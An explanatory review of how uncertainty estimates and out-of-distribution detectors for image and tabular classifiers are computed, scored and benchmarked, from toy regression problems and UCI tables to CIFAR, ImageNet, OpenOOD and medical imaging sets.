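# Testing uncertainty estimates and out-of-distribution detection on high-dimensional data

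## What do uncertainty and out-of-distribution methods do, and how are they scored?

Uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection are related fields of machine learning concerned with how far to trust a model's output. An uncertainty method attaches a probability, a variance or an interval to each prediction. An out-of-distribution method gives each input a score that should be high when the input is unlike the model's training data. Both help users decide whether to act on the output, discard it or pass the case to a person.

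Uncertainty and out-of-distribution methods are needed because a classifier can assign high probability to a class even when an input belongs to none of its classes. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) gave a photo of a house number from the SVHN dataset to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, birds and trucks. None of the ten classes fits a house number, but the network still put 99% of its probability on one of them, compared with 100% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 picture. A user who looked only at the probabilities would have had almost no way to tell the two pictures apart.

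### Terms

Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). In image classification, OOD usually means an image of a class the model was not trained on, such as a picture of a car given to a classifier of animals. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, proposed a formal definition, which earlier papers lacked. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability lies in regions where the ID distribution has almost none.

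The house number is an example of semantic shift, a change in what the image shows. Covariate shift is a change in how the image looks (blur, style, camera) with the classes unchanged. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because the right answer is still "dog".

Near-OOD data closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD data plainly differ from them. ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, includes the dinosaur triceratops but not *Tyrannosaurus rex*. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses pictures of *Tyrannosaurus rex* as near-OOD images. Photographs of bare textures are far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues classify test sets as near or far by their content for CIFAR-10, but they found content too ambiguous for ImageNet because it has so many classes. They sorted the ImageNet test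 sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, so "near-OOD" there means hard to detect and not necessarily similar to the training classes.

Uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a retinal photograph spoiled by a camera fault stays ambiguous no matter how many other photographs a hospital collects. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove, such as doubt about a disease with only three training examples.

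"Dimension" has three senses, and arguments about high-dimensional data often slide between them.

- The input dimension is the number of values in one input. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072. The retinal photographs that Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, give their networks are 512 × 512 pixels in three colours, or 786,432 values.
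- The feature dimension is the length of the vector a network computes before its final layer. It can be far smaller than the input dimension. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, work with 512 features for CIFAR-10.
- The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which real data vary. Imagine pictures of one chair, each 64 × 64 pixels, that differ only in the angle of the chair. Each picture holds at least 4,096 values, but the intrinsic dimension is one.

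### Scores from one trained classifier

Most of a classifier's layers turn an input $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$. The last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A post-hoc detector computes a score $S(x)$ from a trained network without retraining it. In the formulas below, a higher $S$ means a more unusual input, but several of the original papers use the opposite sign.

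**Maximum softmax probability.** The oldest of these scores is the largest class probability, with a minus sign:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k \, p(k \mid x)$$

The intuition behind the score is that a network tends to spread its probability across more classes when an input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with the term "out-of-distribution detection". They warned against taking the probabilities literally. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But a randomly chosen digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen patch of noise 90% of the time.

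**Maximum logit.** Softmax depends only on the differences between logits and discards their overall size. In a network with three classes, logits of 9, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 99.9%, and so do logits of 5, −2 and −3. The maximum logit keeps the difference:

$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_k f_k(x)$$

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to prefer the maximum logit to the softmax score. A classifier with hundreds of classes has many that look alike, so it may split its probability among several breeds when given an image of an ordinary dog. The top probability is then low because the breeds are hard to tell apart, and the softmax score wrongly marks the image as unusual. The maximum logit can stay high in this case because two logits can be high at once. A 2025 review, *Out-of-distribution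 detection in 3D applications*, still lists the maximum logit as a strong baseline.

**Energy.** This score pools all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1. Energy is a smoothed version of the negative maximum logit, and it is low when at least one class fits strongly. In the opening example the CIFAR-10 picture had an energy of −11.19 and the house number −7.11, a clear gap where the softmax values nearly coincided. Liu and colleagues derive the link between the two scores at $T = 1$:

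$$\log \max_k p(k \mid x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x)$$

Applying the identity to the reported numbers gives largest logits of about 11.2 and 7.1, so the maximum logit alone would have separated this pair just as well.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks the probability density of the inputs. This argument is weaker than the measurements, because adding the same amount to every logit of an image changes its energy but not the classifier's training loss. Ordinary training therefore does not force energy to follow density. Whether energy follows density closely enough to be useful is an empirical question.

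**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, moved from the logits back to the features. They compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and take the distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

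The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it, so a step of a given length counts for less in directions where ID features vary widely. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Sun and colleagues tested whether their own networks' features were normally distributed and rejected normality.

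"Mahalanobis detector" can refer to more than one procedure. Lee and colleagues add two refinements to the basic distance formula: a small perturbation of the input and a weighted sum of distances from several layers. With CIFAR-10 as ID, SVHN as OOD and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the refinements together raised the share of SVHN images detected from 54.5% to 96.4%.

**k-nearest-neighbour distance.** Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption. They scale every feature vector to length one, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, store the vectors of all training images, and measure the distance from a new image to its $k$-th closest stored neighbour $z_{(k)}$:

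$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

An input far from its $k$-th nearest neighbour lies in a sparse part of feature space. $k$ was 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Scaling matters, since unscaled distances from a standard classifier did poorly. A user can set the threshold without any OOD data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), for instance, computes the same distance for every reference point and sets the threshold so that only a chosen fraction of those distances exceed it.

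### Likelihood under a density model

A more direct approach ignores the classifier and trains a generative model to estimate the density $p_\theta(x)$ of the inputs themselves. The score is

$$S_{\text{dens}}(x) = -\log p_\theta(x)$$

and an improbable input should get a high one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that it can come out backwards. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes the density exactly, on CIFAR-10. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p_\theta(x)$ divided by the input dimension, so that lower means likelier. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions the gap comes to about 3,300 bits in favour of images the model had never seen. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. With SVHN as the training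 set, the reversal disappeared.

### Averaging over many networks

Every score so far relies on a single setting of the network's weights. Bayesian methods and their relatives use many settings that all fit the training data reasonably well, and average the predictions:

$$\bar p(k \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(k \mid x, w_m)$$

The networks' predictions should agree where the training data determine the answer, but they can differ elsewhere. The three common methods obtain the weights $w_m$ in different ways.

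Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty using only one trained network. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep dropout on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times, and take the mean and variance of the outputs. They prove that training with dropout is a form of approximate Bayesian inference.

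A deep ensemble is simpler but takes more compute. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains several networks, five by default, on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different data order.

A variational Bayesian network learns a probability distribution over its weights. The ideal would be the exact posterior, the distribution of weights given the training data $D$, but nobody can compute it for a network of practical size. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, replace it with a simple distribution $q(w \mid \theta)$, typically a Gaussian with its own mean and spread for each weight, and minimise

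$$\mathcal{F}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\left[q(w \mid \theta) \,\Vert\, P(w)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log P(D \mid w)\right]$$

The KL term measures how far $q$ is from the prior $P(w)$, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. The other term favors a good fit to the data. To predict, one draws sets of weights from $q$ and averages their predictions. The method uses about twice as many parameters.

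To turn the averaged probabilities into one number, Filos and colleagues use the predictive entropy:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k \bar p(k \mid x) \log \bar p(k \mid x)$$

The entropy of the averaged prediction mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Two networks might both give a patient a 50% chance of disease, agreeing that the image is ambiguous, or one might give 0% and the other 100%. The average is 50% in both cases, so its entropy is log 2 in both. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks from the entropy of the average isolates the disagreement, which is zero in the first case and log 2 in the second.

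For a numerical target the split is explicit. If network $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, the ensemble's variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left[ \sigma_m^2(x) + \left(\mu_m(x) - \hat\mu(x)\right)^2 \right]$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average of the means. The $\sigma_m^2$ part estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the squared differences estimate epistemic uncertainty.

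### Scoring a detector, with an example

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. Random ranking scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower values are better.

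In a made-up example, five ID images score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and five OOD images score 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. There are 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The OOD images at 5, 6 and 7 each score higher than four ID images, and those at 9 and 10 score higher than all five. So 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 22 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 22/25, or 88%.

For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID images. With only five ID images, that means accepting all five, so the detector must accept every score up to 8. It therefore also accepts the OOD images at 5, 6 and 7, and FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%. Without the unusual ID image at 8, AUROC would be 100% and FPR95 would be 0%.

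Papers differ on which class they call "positive", and the choice changes FPR95. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues treat ID as positive, as in the calculation above. So does *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector. Lee and colleagues do too, but they report the share of OOD inputs caught, which is 100% minus FPR95. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs, and their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. On the ten scores above, a threshold that catches all five OOD images flags everything from 5 upwards, including the ID image at 8. FPR95 is then 1/5, or 20%, compared with 60% under the other convention.

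AUROC is the same whether ID or OOD inputs are the positive class, as long as the scores are reversed to match. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), another common metric, depends on that choice. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against photographs of scenes, AUPR was 89% with ID as positive and 97% with OOD as positive, while AUROC was 95% in both cases.

The direction of the score is also easy to get wrong. Liu and colleagues expect OOD inputs to have *higher* energy. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives the same formula, including the minus sign, but describes OOD inputs as having *lower* energy. Following that description would turn an AUROC of 88% into 12%. In the original paper, Liu and colleagues also fine-tune networks to push ID energies below one margin and OOD energies above another. They list ranges of −3 to −7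 for the ID margin and −15 to −27 for the OOD margin, which look swapped because they would leave no gap between the groups.

### Scoring probabilities and intervals

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores the probability a model gave to the correct answer $y_i$, averaged over $N$ test inputs:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) penalty for an input is 0.69 if the model gave the correct label a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. NLL is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score only by stating the true probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use both NLL and the Brier score, another proper rule, which is based on the squared error of the probabilities.

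Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. Of all the predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_R$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \frac{|B_r|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_r) - \text{conf}(B_r) \right|$$

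If 100 predictions have 90% confidence and 70 are right, their bin has a gap of 0.2 between confidence and accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps across bins, so it depends somewhat on the choice of bins. A model can also have a low ECE without being useful. For example, on ten equally common classes, a classifier that ignores the image and gives every class 10% has an ECE of zero.

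For numerical predictions the counterpart is interval coverage, the share of true values that fall inside a method's prediction intervals. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, ask for 90%. If $C(x_i)$ is the interval for input $x_i$,

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,y_i \in C(x_i)\,\right]$$

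A model that predicts a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has a 90% interval of $\mu \pm 1.645\,\sigma$. Coverage is the fraction of true values that fall inside their intervals. If it is below 90%, the intervals are too narrow and the model is overconfident. Very wide intervals contain nearly every true value, so coverage is hard to interpret without the interval width.

### Detecting OOD inputs, detecting errors and stating probabilities

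People often use one score for three different tasks. Hendrycks and Gimpel separated two of them from the start: detecting inputs from a different distribution and detecting inputs the classifier gets wrong. Both tasks can use the same score and metric, but they compare different groups of inputs. For their CIFAR-100 classifier, the maximum softmax probability separated in-distribution images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 91%, and correctly classified images from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 87%.

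Detecting new classes and detecting errors can call for opposite decisions. If a classifier labels a blurry image of a dog as a cat, a new-class detector should accept the image because dogs are among the training classes, but an error detector should flag it because the label is wrong. In the hospital setting of Filos and colleagues, a model refers its most uncertain cases to a doctor. This is mainly error detection, since a doctor should check an ambiguous retinal image even if it comes from the same clinic and camera as the training data.

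Calibration has to be measured separately, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a classifier might be right half the time, with a confidence of 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC for detecting errors is 100%, but it is badly calibrated because its confidence is far above its accuracy. The classifier that gives every class 10% has the reverse problem, with perfect calibration but an AUROC of 50%.

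Calibration hardly makes sense on images of unknown classes. No available label is correct, so any confidence is too high, and NLL can't be computed without a correct class. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ask only that the network's uncertainty be high on such images. With numerical targets, an unfamiliar input can still have a true value to compare with the predicted interval, so coverage can be measured as usual. For example, Gustafsson and colleagues train a model to estimate the volume of the heart's left ventricle from ultrasound images taken at the end of contraction, when the volume is small, and test it on images taken just before contraction, when the volume is large.

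## Which benchmarks are commonly used, and what does each test?

Researchers compute these metrics on datasets that range from 20 made-up points to more than a million photographs.

### Toy problems in one and two dimensions

The smallest benchmarks have a single input and a numerical target, so one plot can show the data, the prediction and the error bars. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, drew 20 inputs at random between −4 and 4 and set each target to

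$$y = x^3 + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 9)$$

One benchmark compares the error bars from several methods of fitting a network with 100 hidden units with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC draws sets of weights from the network's posterior and gets very close to the exact answer if it runs long enough. It is usually too slow for large networks, but 30,000 draws were feasible here.

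Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested whether error bars widen, as they should, in the gap between two clusters of inputs along a noisy sine curve. HMC's error bars widened, but those from mean-field variational inference, which treats all weights as independent, were about as narrow in the gap as at the data. Both methods used the same network, so the approximation was at fault. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, repeated the test with five-dimensional inputs. They could no longer plot the whole input space, so they plotted the uncertainty along the straight line between the two clusters.

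Two moons is a common toy problem for classification. The points form two interlocking crescents in the plane, one for each class, and researchers colour each location by the model's uncertainty. An ordinary classifier tends to be uncertain only in a band between the crescents, and is confident even far from the data. A method that captures epistemic uncertainty should be confident only near the crescents.

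### The UCI regression tables

The University of California, Irvine (UCI) hosts a public repository of datasets, many of them small tables. Hernández-Lobato and Adams picked ten with a numerical target, such as the strength of concrete or the price of houses in Boston. Nine have 4 to 16 input columns, and the tenth, whose target is a song's release year, has 90. The smallest table has 308 rows and the largest has 515,345.

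In their protocol, each network has one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest tables. They train on a random 90% of the rows and test on the other 10%, and for most tables they average the results over 20 splits. The scores are the root mean squared error and the log-likelihood, which is the NLL with its sign reversed. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines*, call this protocol one of the most popular ways to compare Bayesian methods for neural networks. *BALI* (2024) still uses the 20 splits and 50 hidden units, and takes the scores of four rival methods directly from earlier papers.

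A random split draws the training and test rows from the same distribution, so the standard protocol doesn't test distribution shift. Log-likelihood improves with accuracy as well as with better uncertainty estimates, so a method can score well just by predicting more accurately.

Foong, Li and colleagues designed the "gap" splits to test for shift. They sort the rows by one input column and hold out the middle third for testing. They keep a tenth of the remaining rows for validation and train on the rest. They repeat this for every input column, so 13 input columns give 13 splits.

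A row from the middle third of one column may look ordinary in all the other columns, so a gap in one column is not always a real shift. If the column has little to do with the target, there is no reason to expect a model to be less certain in the gap. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) therefore cuts gaps only in columns that correlate strongly with the target, such as the number of rooms for house prices. The original results also suggest that the splits vary in difficulty. A single network with no Bayesian averaging was competitive with the Bayesian methods across the gap on three tables but failed catastrophically on two others.

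Newer papers create the shift in other ways. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) divides the rows of a table into two clusters and trains mostly on the more spread-out one. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) splits each of seven engineering datasets along one variable, with a soft and a hard shift. On its Concrete dataset, the hard shift leaves only about 8 test points per random seed, so one extra miss changes the measured coverage by 12.5 percentage points.

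### Small images

MNIST consists of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Researchers often pair it with Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes in the same format, or with NotMNIST, which has the letters A to J in many typefaces. For colour images, they usually pair CIFAR-10 with SVHN, which has pictures of house numbers.

These are mostly far-OOD tests. Zhang and colleagues point out that digits differ from CIFAR-10 pictures in low-level statistics as well as meaning. A detector could therefore do well by detecting plain backgrounds or smooth colours, without any information about which objects the classifier was trained to recognise.

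One way to remove this shortcut is to split a single dataset, for example by training on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and using the other four as OOD. The two sets of images then differ mainly in class. Zhang and colleagues accept that this suits near-OOD detection, but object that it makes an already small problem even smaller.

### ImageNet and OpenOOD

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, argued that results on small, low-resolution images with few classes do not carry over to large-scale classification. They took ImageNet-1K as ID and assembled four OOD test sets:

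- 10,000 photographs of 110 kinds of plants from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures
- 10,000 photographs of 50 nature scenes, such as forests and icebergs, from SUN
- 10,000 photographs of 50 kinds of scenes from Places
- all 5,640 images of Textures

Huang and Li chose the plant and scene categories by hand to avoid overlap with the ImageNet classes. SUN and Places cover similar scenes, so scenes get half the weight in an average over the benchmark's four out-of-distribution sets. Networks commonly take ImageNet pictures at 224 × 224 pixels, but Huang and Li used 480 × 480, or 691,200 values per image.

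OpenOOD v1.5 (Zhang et al.) has four standard settings. When CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD images come from MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places. The CIFAR-100 setting uses the same OOD datasets, except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD set. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ very little in style because both are subsets of the same older collection.

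For ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that its makers selected by hand. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The fourth setting, ImageNet-200, uses 200 of the 1,000 classes with the same OOD sets, so experiments take less compute and researchers can compare results for 200 and 1,000 classes.

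Many detectors have settings to tune, such as $k$ in the nearest-neighbour distance. Several earlier papers tuned them on the test images, which makes the results too optimistic. OpenOOD v1.5 reserves separate ID and OOD images for tuning, and the OOD tuning images share no classes with the OOD test sets. For CIFAR, the OOD tuning images come from Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD source, and for ImageNet, they come from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD source. Tuning may therefore favour different kinds of detectors on CIFAR and ImageNet.

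OpenOOD v1.5 also has "full-spectrum" versions of its two ImageNet settings. These add blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the training classes to the ID test images. A detector that flags these pictures as OOD scores lower.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a newer test set from ImageNet itself. They started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Annotators checked each image using a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar classes. They confirmed that 655 images show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet labels an electric ray. Another 962 contained an ImageNet class, and the annotators could not decide on the remaining 980.

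The 655 images went through the same collection process as the ID images, so a detector can't rely on a difference in source. The people who first labelled the images mislabelled them, and detectors do worse on them than on any other common ImageNet test set. The set is small for a test covering 522 kinds of objects. If a detector accepts about half of the images, its FPR95 has a standard error of about 2 percentage points from random sampling alone.

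### Retinal photographs and regression from images

The retinal benchmark of Filos and colleagues has 35,126 training photographs and 53,576 test photographs. Specialists graded each one from 0 (no disease) to 4, and the model must predict whether the grade is 2 or higher, which counts as sight-threatening. The benchmark measures accuracy on the cases the model does not refer to a doctor. A second test set comes from India, with a different patient population and different cameras.

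Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) turned this into two tasks in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. One keeps the change of country between training and test images. In the other, models train on 33,545 images with grades 0 to 2 and are tested on 3,524 images with grades 3 and 4. The two classes, sight-threatening and not sight-threatening, stay the same, so this task does not test detection of new classes. All the grade 3 and 4 images are sight-threatening, so a model that always gave that answer would get them all right. Results on these images therefore have to be read together with results on ordinary test images.

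For numerical targets, Gustafsson and colleagues assembled eight image datasets with different kinds of shift between training and test images. The datasets test whether prediction intervals that are well calibrated on familiar data keep their coverage after the shift.

### Medical benchmarks added since 2025

OpenOOD has no medical images. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, built three medical benchmarks in its format from 14 datasets:

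- The tissue benchmark uses crops of 50 × 50 pixels from microscope slides, and the model decides whether a crop shows a dividing cell, a lookalike or neither. Other scanners provide the covariate shift. Other types of cancer, some of them from dogs, are near-OOD.
- The surgery benchmark uses video frames from gallbladder operations, and the model names the instrument. Smoke provides the covariate shift, frames with other instruments are near-OOD, and eye surgery is far-OOD.
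- The brain benchmark uses MRI scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. Scans with strokes or tumours are near-OOD, and scans of the heart or abdomen are far-OOD.

Unlike OpenOOD, the benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues tests whether a detector can separate covariate-shifted images from the training data, because a hospital with little data may be unable to train a model that copes with a new scanner. A detector that ignores such shifts would do well on OpenOOD's full-spectrum test but badly on this one. For a model trained on MRI, Gutbrod and colleagues also count CT scans of the same patients as near-OOD, even though the diagnoses are unchanged, because the model is unlikely to read them correctly.

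Other medical benchmarks define far-OOD differently. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses 300 ordinary ImageNet photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses images from other medical datasets, all resized to 128 × 128 pixels. Gutbrod and colleagues consider everyday photographs of limited relevance to medicine. In a hospital, a scan of the wrong organ is a more plausible mistake than an everyday photograph.

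### Sizes compared

| Benchmark | Input dimension | Classes | Training inputs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic curve | 1 | numerical target | 20 | Agreement of error bars with an HMC reference |
| Two moons | 2 | 2 | generated as needed | Whether uncertainty rises away from the data |
| UCI tables, standard splits | 4–16 (one has 90) | numerical target | about 280 to 464,000 | Accuracy and likelihood without shift |
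| UCI tables, gap splits | 4–16 | numerical target | 60% of the rows | Uncertainty between two regions of data |
| MNIST with Fashion-MNIST or NotMNIST | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | Far-OOD detection |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | Far-OOD detection with SVHN; near and far in OpenOOD |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 50,000 | Near- and far-OOD detection with more classes |
| ImageNet-200 | 150,528 at 224 × 224 | 200 | about 250,000 | Near- and far-OOD detection on larger photographs |
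| ImageNet-1K | 150,528 at 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 1.2 million | Near- and far-OOD detection with many classes |
| Retinal photographs | 786,432 at 512 × 512 | 2 | 35,126 | Referral of likely errors, with and without shift |

The datasets in the table differ in more than input dimension. ImageNet-1K has 49 times the input dimension of CIFAR-10 and 100 times as many classes, so a worse score on ImageNet-1K does not by itself show that dimension is the cause. The retinal photographs have over five times the input dimension of ImageNet-1K but only two classes.

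### The case for small benchmarks

Small benchmarks take little computing time. Hernández-Lobato and Adams's method took 13 seconds on the Boston housing table and under two hours on the half-million songs. Band and colleagues used more than 100 days of computing on Google's TPU chips, plus 20 days on graphics processors, to tune and compare methods on the retinal tasks, which few groups can do for every new idea.

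Failures on a small problem are also easier to explain. Foong, Li and colleagues saw the narrow error bars in their one-dimensional plot and could prove why a simplified version of the network must produce them. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of rectified units, fixed input weights and independent random output weights $w_i$ and bias $b$. The variance of its output is

$$\mathrm{Var}[y(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

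where each $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of the input. Every term in the sum is convex, so the total is convex too. A convex function can't be higher between two points than it is at both of them, so the network cannot be more uncertain in the gap than at both clusters. An average score on a thousand-class image benchmark would hardly have led anyone to this explanation.

The true uncertainty is unknown for most real datasets (Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg, 2022, *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*). Running HMC on a toy problem partly makes up for this by providing a near-exact reference. Such references are easiest to get on small problems, but HMC samples now also exist for ResNets, a widely used family of image networks. These samples are difficult to produce and take a lot of computation, according to Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding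 Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*.

Critics object most to the UCI tables. Filos and colleagues compare them to MNIST and say that relying on them steers research toward methods that do not scale. Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, similarly say the protocol is limited to a single layer of 50 units because many of the computationally demanding methods tested on it cannot handle anything bigger.

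Farquhar's 2022 thesis repeats the criticism but warns against dropping UCI. Research on Bayesian deep learning already focuses heavily on image classification and could neglect regression without UCI. Regression errors have no upper limit, so a predicted house price can be off by any amount, whereas a classifier's penalty for each mistake is fixed if all misclassifications count equally. There are also specific reasons to expect many current methods to do worse on regression. Farquhar had little to gain from this defence, since the method in the thesis does worse on the UCI tables than methods that need more computation.

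This is a stronger argument for testing on regression problems than for using these ten tables in particular. Farquhar would accept other regression problems instead. The image datasets of Gustafsson and colleagues could be one replacement.

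## How far does OOD detection fall on larger image datasets?

### An early test on seven datasets

OOD detectors that do well on small images often do much worse on larger ones. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) showed this early on in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. They tested detectors on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits with 784 values per image to STL-10, whose 96 × 96 colour photographs have 27,648 values each.

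They also changed the test procedure. The usual evaluation had two datasets, one ID and one OOD, so researchers could tune a detector on the same kind of OOD images they tested it on. A user can't do that, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. The new procedure, OD-test, needs three datasets:

1. Train the model on a source dataset, such as handwritten digits.
2. Set the detector's threshold so that it best separates the source images from a second dataset, such as pictures of clothes.
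3. Keep the threshold, and test the detector on source images and a third dataset it has never seen, such as letters.

Shafaei and colleagues repeated these steps for every compatible combination of three datasets, for a total of 308 experiments per method. ID and OOD images counted equally, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The most obvious solution is to train an ordinary neural network to tell the source images from the second dataset. This network was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its accuracy averaged only 68% on the third. A network can separate digits from clothes without learning anything that would also separate digits from letters. In general, the methods with the most freedom to fit the second dataset did best in the two-dataset test and dropped the most in OD-test.

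Nearest-neighbour methods were competitive at 784 dimensions, but their accuracy approached chance on the larger images. These methods mostly measured distances between raw pixels, so the result is weak evidence about the later detector of Sun and colleagues, which measures distances between a trained network's features. ODIN, which divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters the input before computing the softmax score, was the best method overall, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles were also unreliable, and dropout did better than an ensemble of five networks.

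The datasets differed in number of classes as well as image size. Most methods also lost a lot of accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes but images of the same size.

OD-test accuracies are also not comparable with AUROC, because a detector can fail OD-test either by ranking the images badly or by ranking them well but having its threshold in the wrong place. Suppose digits score between 1 and 2, letters between 3 and 4, and clothes between 9 and 10. A threshold of 6 separates digits from clothes perfectly but accepts every letter as a digit. The accuracy on digits and letters is then 50%, although the AUROC is 100%.

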